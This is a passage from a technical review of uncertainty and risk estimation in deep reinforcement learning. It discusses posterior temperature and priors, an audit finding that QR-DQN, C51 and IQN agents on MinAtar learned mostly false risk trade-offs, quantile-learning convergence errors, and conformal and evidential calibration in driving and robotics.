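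The difference matters most for large weights. A weight more than five standard deviations from the mean is about 1,500 times as likely under a Laplace distribution as under a normal one. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs would have about 14 such weights on average under the Laplace prior and almost certainly none under the normal prior. A normal prior can therefore make it hard for the agent to learn the correct values if they require a few large weights.

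Van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation and changed nothing else. At a temperature of 1, the Laplace prior significantly improved returns on MinAtar over 30 seeds, with almost no extra computation. They then learned a separate prior for each layer from networks trained in other environments. These learned priors raised returns again and nearly closed the gap between the two temperatures in Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix.

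Neither prior made much difference at a temperature of 0. The improvement does not seem to come from better regularisation, which should have helped the point estimates too. It is also more convincing than the result for the error distributions, because the agent at a temperature of 1 improved while the comparison agent stayed about the same. The learned prior also helped in games that were not used to learn it, although all the networks were small and had similar architectures.

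### Why a narrower posterior can help

A cold posterior is not necessarily overconfident, because lowering the temperature can correct a posterior that was too wide. With a normal prior and normal errors, lowering the temperature to 0.1 has exactly the same effect on the posterior as dividing the assumed variances of the prior and the errors by ten. Van der Vaart and colleagues assumed that errors on MinAtar had a standard deviation of 0.56. If the true standard deviation were 0.18, a temperature of 0.1 would correct the noise level almost exactly. In a deterministic environment, where the errors can shrink towards zero, any fixed noise level eventually becomes too high.

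This cannot be the whole explanation. Van der Vaart and colleagues tuned both standard deviations on Breakout, and the ranges they searched included values equivalent to temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01. With an exact sampler, the search could therefore have found those narrower posteriors without cooling. Either the 90 trials missed the better settings, or the approximate sampler works better with less noise in its updates. The experiments do not show which.

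A posterior that is too wide hurts performance even when a task requires exploration. If random variation in its sampled values makes an agent choose wrongly 5% of the time, it completes a sequence of 20 correct moves in only 36% of games, even if it has already learned those moves. Differences between the ten point estimates may be more useful for exploration, because each estimate is a trained network whose values are consistent across many states. Sampling noise in thousands of weights can produce value functions that make little sense, as the approximation with independent weights did in the linear bandits.

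Narrowing the posterior can also make Thompson sampling worse. With Phan and colleagues' misleading prior, a temperature of 0.09 usually kept the agent from trying the better action for the whole simulation. Mazumdar and colleagues widen the posterior to protect against such bad starts, and *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) proves regret bounds for posteriors that give the data less than full weight. These proofs assume a suitable model of the rewards, but a deep Q-learning agent may have the wrong prior, the wrong error distribution and an inaccurate sampler together.

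A temperature that gives high returns may also be unsuitable for other uses of the same posterior. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation of a normal posterior to about a third of its original value. If the limit on epistemic uncertainty stayed the same, an agent like Hoel and colleagues' truck would then use its backup policy less often, even though it had learned nothing new about the traffic.

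## Testing learned risk estimates against the environment

A risk-averse agent relies on the spread of its learned return distribution, but its score does not show whether that spread is accurate. An agent can play well by comparing average returns and still be wrong about which of two actions is riskier.

In a simulator, the tester can compare the network's quantiles with sampled returns. They save the complete state of the game at some decision, force one action, let the agent play on as usual and record the return. They repeat this a few thousand times from the same saved state, then do the same for the other action. The recorded returns are samples from each action's true return distribution.

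The policy that chooses later actions has to stay fixed, because returns depend on it. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some earlier tests trained each network under its own improving policy, then compared its predicted distribution with returns from a separate reference policy. A difference between the policies can then look like an error in the predicted distribution.

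A second mistake, which is harder to notice, is reusing the same random numbers in every repeat. Copying a game usually copies its random number generator too, so every repeat plays out identically. A lever that pays 0 or 10 coins at random would then pay the same amount 2,000 times, and a network that had correctly learned 0, 0, 10, 10 would appear to predict risk that didn't exist. Prasad (2026) made this mistake in the first audit in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* and wrongly concluded that all the risk was false. Prasad noticed only because a game with random events was behaving deterministically. Giving every copy a new random seed prevents the problem.

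Sharing random numbers between actions can, however, be useful for comparing their average returns, because luck that affects both actions equally cancels out. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) gives the continuation policy the same random numbers for every action within a repeat, but runs five repeats per action.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy at a decision

Suppose an agent pulls ten levers equally often. Nine always pay 5 coins, and the tenth pays 0 or 10 at random. A forecast of exactly 5 coins is right for 90% of pulls, so it passes a test of 90% coverage, yet it is wrong every time the agent pulls the tenth lever. To choose between that lever and a safe one, the agent needs to know how accurate the forecast is for each lever, which average coverage doesn't show.

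Other errors look serious on average but barely affect choices. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learned distributions with real returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. IQN's central 80% interval contained only 5% of the returns. With the two means aligned, it contained 97%, because the learned spread was about twice the real one. Shifting every action's distribution by the same amount would not change the agent's ranking of the actions. Doubling every spread would make a risk-averse agent too cautious, but it would still rank the actions correctly by risk.

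A model can be more accurate on average and still lead to worse decisions. In a robot navigation test in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble had a lower prediction error than a single learned model (0.90 compared with 1.47). However, the robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with the ensemble, compared with 14% when it used the single model.

Prasad therefore looks for states where the learned distributions could change a risk-averse agent's choice. For the two actions with the highest learned means, μ₁ and μ₂, the excess Wasserstein gap is

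Δ = (1/N) Σ |θᵢ(s,a₁) − θᵢ(s,a₂)| − |μ₁ − μ₂|

The first term is the average distance between matching quantiles, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. Subtracting the difference in means leaves the part due to the two distributions crossing. If one lever always pays 4 coins and another has quantiles 0, 0, 10, 10, the average distance is (4 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 5 and the means differ by 1, so the gap is 4. For two levers with quantiles 0, 0, 10, 10 and 1, 1, 11, 11, both terms are 1 and the gap is 0. The second lever is better at every quantile, so the first can't rank higher under any monotone risk measure.

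A positive gap means that each action is better at some quantiles, so the choice may depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Prasad treats a positive gap as a claim that the actions involve a risk trade-off. The gap suits CVaR, which is monotone, but would miss some mistakes by UA-DQN. UA-DQN's standard-deviation penalty can make an agent refuse a free prize even though the gap between accepting and refusing is zero.

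Two samples of real returns from the same distribution differ by chance, so their estimated gap is usually positive even when the true gap is zero. At one Breakout state with highly variable returns, samples of 200 gave an average false gap of about 0.07, and one in twenty false gaps exceeded about 0.22. Prasad's second audit used a small fixed threshold and confirmed two thirds of the claims, but all of these confirmations were due to noise. Samples of 2,000 reduce the false gap to about a third of that size, and the final audit also measures the false gap at each state.

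### The 2026 audit

Prasad's final audit, published in July 2026, covers 33 agents trained on the MinAtar versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Each game had five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents. Prasad collected 2,000 states from each agent's play, ranked them by the learned gap and tested 49 from different parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Each test used 2,000 real returns for each of the two actions.

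A claim counts as refuted if the learned gap exceeds the largest gap the real returns could plausibly produce, taken as the 97.5th percentile of resampled estimates. Noise raises this percentile, which favours the network. A claim counts as confirmed if the real gap is clearly larger than the gap between two halves of one action's returns. Some claims are neither. Both tests correct for the large number of states.

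| Agent | Breakout: top claims refuted | Seaquest: top claims refuted | Asterix: top claims refuted | Claims confirmed, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% | 0 of 441 |

The clearest errors were in Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the network's distributions for the two actions crossed, with gaps of up to 0.44. Such states made up 14 of the 70 top-ranked QR-DQN states in Breakout.

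In the rest of the ranking, Prasad refuted only 5–20% of the claims. Small gaps are hard to distinguish from noise, so this lower rate does not show that those claims are more accurate. Ranking by size also tends to put the largest errors at the top. To allow for both effects, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's gaps among its tested states and repeated the analysis. On average, Prasad refuted 79% of the top claims before shuffling and 81% after, so the networks placed their largest gaps no better than chance.

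However, the shuffling test has little power if the games contain almost no real trade-offs, because when the true gap is zero everywhere, a large learned gap is equally wrong wherever it appears. The same problem affects the correlations between learned and real gaps, which averaged between −0.11 and 0.08 across agents and games. The audit is strong evidence that the largest trade-offs the networks predicted were not real, but weaker evidence that the networks would fail to detect a real one.

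Prasad also tested two ready-made QR-DQN agents on full Atari games, using 1,000 returns per action. The test refuted all 14 top claims in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where most learned gaps were too small to refute. These agents had trained without sticky actions, the random repeats that the test added. The false spread therefore could not have come from randomness in their training environment, but the test does not show what an agent would learn from an environment that was random throughout. Prasad lists an Atari agent trained with sticky actions as the main missing test.

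The audit has a single author, so independent replication would be valuable. It should also be affordable, since Prasad released the code and raw returns and spent less than $9 on computing.

### A game with known risks

To check that the audit could confirm real risks, Prasad built a ten-step corridor. At each step, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 points and a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see the value of g, which ranges from 0 to 2. Three QR-DQN agents trained in this corridor.

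The audit confirmed 143 of 147 claimed trade-offs (97%). The other four came from states with g = 0, where no trade-off existed. The learned and real gaps correlated at 0.92. Choosing by learned CVaR selected the safer action in 99–100% of the states where one action was clearly safer. In a version with weaker gambles, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the claimed trade-offs at every level of g above 0, including 0.05.

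This rules out the explanation that the audit was too insensitive to confirm anything, and it shows that QR-DQN can learn real risks. But the corridor is much easier than most games, because the agent sees the size of the gamble and gets the result at once. Prasad notes that there is no comparable test for faint risks that depend on how a game unfolds.

### Choosing the safer action

The audit's most practical test used top-ranked states where one of the two actions clearly had the higher CVaR in the real returns. Prasad checked whether that action also had the higher learned CVaR, and whether it had the higher learned mean. These are the results for QR-DQN at α = 0.1.

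| Game | States | Learned CVaR picks the safer action | Learned mean picks the safer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

An action can be safer without a trade-off because it is better overall. Since the audit confirmed no trade-offs, the test may mostly measure whether the lower quantiles rank the actions better than the mean does. In Breakout they did, and using them reduced the average loss in CVaR from 1.36 to 0.20. In Seaquest, ignoring risk would have been better than using the learned CVaR.

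The Seaquest result is barely statistically significant at α = 0.1 and more clearly significant at α = 0.25. However, the test treats the 35 states as independent, even though they came from only five networks. IQN's CVaR also helped in Breakout but did worse than the mean in Asterix, and C51's CVaR did worse than the mean in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell from a network's output whether acting on its CVaR estimates would help.

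Evidence from driving is more encouraging. In Hoel and colleagues' intersection test, a limit on the learned aleatoric uncertainty reduced collisions. The environment was actually dangerous, and the test measured accidents. But stopping more often reduces collisions even if the stops are badly chosen. A comparison with the same number of randomly timed stops would show how much the estimate contributed.

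### Why the learned distribution can settle in the wrong place

When a return distribution is learned with a limited number of quantiles, its variance can converge to something other than aleatoric uncertainty, even with unlimited data. This contradicts a common view, expressed by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, that the variance converges to what can reasonably be considered aleatoric uncertainty.

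Suppose a machine pays 1 coin per pull and has a 40% chance of breaking after each pull. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent learns four quantiles. The bootstrapped target is 1 if the machine breaks and 1 + 0.9θⱼ otherwise. The four quantiles θⱼ are equally likely, so each accounts for 15% of the targets. The highest value, 1 + 0.9θ₄, fills the top 15% of the distribution, which includes 0.875, the level θ₄ should estimate. Learning therefore stops only when θ₄ = 1 + 0.9θ₄, which gives θ₄ = 10.

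| Quantile level | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Learned return | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 10 |

A return of 10 would require a machine that never breaks. Two networks that had both converged to this answer would have identical outputs, so Clements and colleagues' estimates would count the false spread as aleatoric. Using more quantiles reduces the error. With 100, the highest still converges to 10, but it has only 1% of the probability.

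Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe a similar case with two states, where two quantiles put half the probability on a return that almost surely never occurs. They prove that quantile learning converges for a fixed policy in a table-based problem, although sometimes to a set of possible answers. If V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest possible returns, the average distance between the learned and true quantile functions in any state is at most

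(V_max − V_min) / (2N(1 − γ))

The bound approaches zero as N grows, but it can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 51 quantiles, the bound is 98, which is nearly the full range of possible returns (0 to 100).

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, show how quickly a table-based learner approaches its final estimates. With a suitable step size, its largest quantile error shrinks roughly as √(N/T), where N is the number of quantiles and T is the number of updates. Doubling the number of quantiles brings the final estimates closer to the truth, but the learner needs about twice as many updates to get equally close to those estimates. The proof assumes that rewards vary smoothly over a range, which excludes coin payments and most game scores.

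These theorems do not cover neural networks or changing policies, and the error they describe probably explains only part of Prasad's results. C51 does not have this error, yet its risk estimates were just as unreliable. In the lost-ball states, a table-based learner with a fixed policy would settle on the single correct return. An error built into the method should also recur across training runs, but the false estimates differed between runs. Where one network gave a top estimate, other networks trained on the same game typically gave one only about 4% as large.

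Stronger, better-trained agents had the problem too. In Breakout, 81% of QR-DQN's top claims were false after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, although the score had risen from 8.6 to 14.4. The network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly. Prasad therefore suspects that the problem comes from a combination all three methods share, in which a neural network learns from bootstrapped targets while its policy changes.

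Results with fixed policies are consistent with that explanation. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) reports that, under a random policy in three small mazes, learned returns closely matched real ones when the training loss met certain conditions. A more direct test would be to freeze a MinAtar agent's policy, train its return distribution further and repeat the audit.

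### The repairs Prasad tried

Prasad first trained QR-DQN agents to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25, using the same rule to choose actions and compute targets. The audit refuted 88–98% of the agents' top claims and confirmed none.

The second repair averaged the quantiles of five networks trained on the same stored experience. It lowered the share of refuted top claims from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight claims in Breakout but none in the other games.

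The ensemble result is relevant to UA-DQN because Clements and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of this kind of list, averaged over the posterior. Five networks are a rough substitute for a posterior. Averaging them also leaves some of the independent error that UA-DQN's covariance estimate removes on average, and neither method removes shared errors. Prasad did not audit UA-DQN, so how far its risk penalty reflects real risk remains untested.

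The third repair was recalibration. Prasad used some of the states to fit a rule that predicts real gaps from learned ones without changing their order, then tested it on the rest. In the corridor, this removed the false trade-offs and kept 98–99% of the real ones. In MinAtar, it shrank the largest predicted trade-offs to 12–22% of their original size and identified no real ones. Prasad concludes that the networks contain no usable information about risk, but the test cannot show whether a network would detect a real trade-off when a game has almost none, because shrinking every prediction is then the correct adjustment.

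### Conformal and evidential methods

Conformal prediction corrects intervals using separate calibration data. In its simplest form, it measures the errors on n calibration examples and makes the interval wide enough to cover about 90% of them. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the standard guarantee that coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the permitted error rate. With α = 0.1 and n = 99, coverage is between 90% and 91%. The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive states in a game are not exchangeable, and changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits.

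In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) deal with both problems by resampling stored steps to resemble the test data. They also approximate each return by adding up a few observed rewards and drawing the rest from the learned distribution. In two small simulated problems, intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles covered too few returns, while the conformal intervals covered about 90%.

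In the version that Gan and colleagues tested, however, every state gets an interval of the same width, centred on its estimated value, so the intervals cannot show that one state is riskier than another. Their guarantee holds on average over test states, like the forecast for the ten levers. Gan and colleagues mention other ways of measuring errors that would let the width vary.

*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) combines conformal calibration with an evidential network, which estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by outputting a distribution over possible means and variances. The agent otherwise chooses actions much like UA-DQN. Over 25 seeds on MinAtar, it learned considerably faster than UA-DQN and reached a higher maximum score in four of the five games.

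These scores do not show that the risk estimates were accurate, because Stutts and colleagues calibrated the estimates against bootstrapped targets, not real returns, and turned off sticky actions. The choice of target matters because estimates can fit their own bootstrapped targets perfectly and still be wrong about the returns. The quantiles learned for the machine that breaks (1, 1, 1.9 and 10) are an example.

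Training can also eliminate the epistemic part of the estimate. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that the usual evidential losses are lowest when the network puts all its probability on a single point, however little data it was trained on. The paper treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic that relies on regularisation and early stopping to keep some epistemic uncertainty.

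*Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) combined networks that learn quantiles with networks that learn probabilities for fixed returns, as C51 does. The two types generalise differently to unfamiliar states, so their disagreement can guide exploration. The agent outperformed existing methods on most tasks, with the largest gains on tasks that required directed exploration. If the two types also make different errors about risk, averaging them might cancel more of the false spread than averaging five similar networks, but Zanger and colleagues did not test this.

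### Evidence from driving and robotics

Recent systems still rely on learned return distributions to control risk. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) train an IQN agent with many attitudes to risk, then choose a policy that is cautious under the worst of them. This protects against choosing the wrong attitude to risk, but not against errors in the quantiles. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) adds a separate safety rule based on the distance between vehicles and adjusts its strictness to the estimated uncertainty.

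Robots that plan with a learned model of their environment, or world model, show mixed results. In 30 simulated multi-agent settings, *MA-WAM* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.96 between predicted and real returns. This is good evidence that the model can rank plans by expected return, but it does not test whether the model can rank them by risk. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robotic world model that also estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The average prediction error was between 10 and 10,000 times the predicted standard deviation. The planning method ignores the uncertainty estimate, so underestimating it does no harm there, but any risk-averse rule that used the estimate would be far too confident.

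A tester working with a physical robot cannot restore a state exactly or repeat an action thousands of times. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a coarser check, comparing the average uncertainty for each task with the robot's success rate over repeated attempts. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applies conformal prediction to 192 recorded steps from a physical robot arm. It changes only the calibration, not the world model, because intervals that suit one policy may not suit another.

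Another approach calibrates the decision instead of the return distribution. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) does this for damaged robots that must choose a route or a safe fallback. It uses 100 calibration robots to set a safety margin that limits how often the planner picks an impossible route. The return distribution need not be accurate everywhere, as long as the margin prevents enough bad choices. The method assumes that a new robot resembles the calibration robots. Its guarantee is also an average, so a particular robot may still fail more often than the limit allows.
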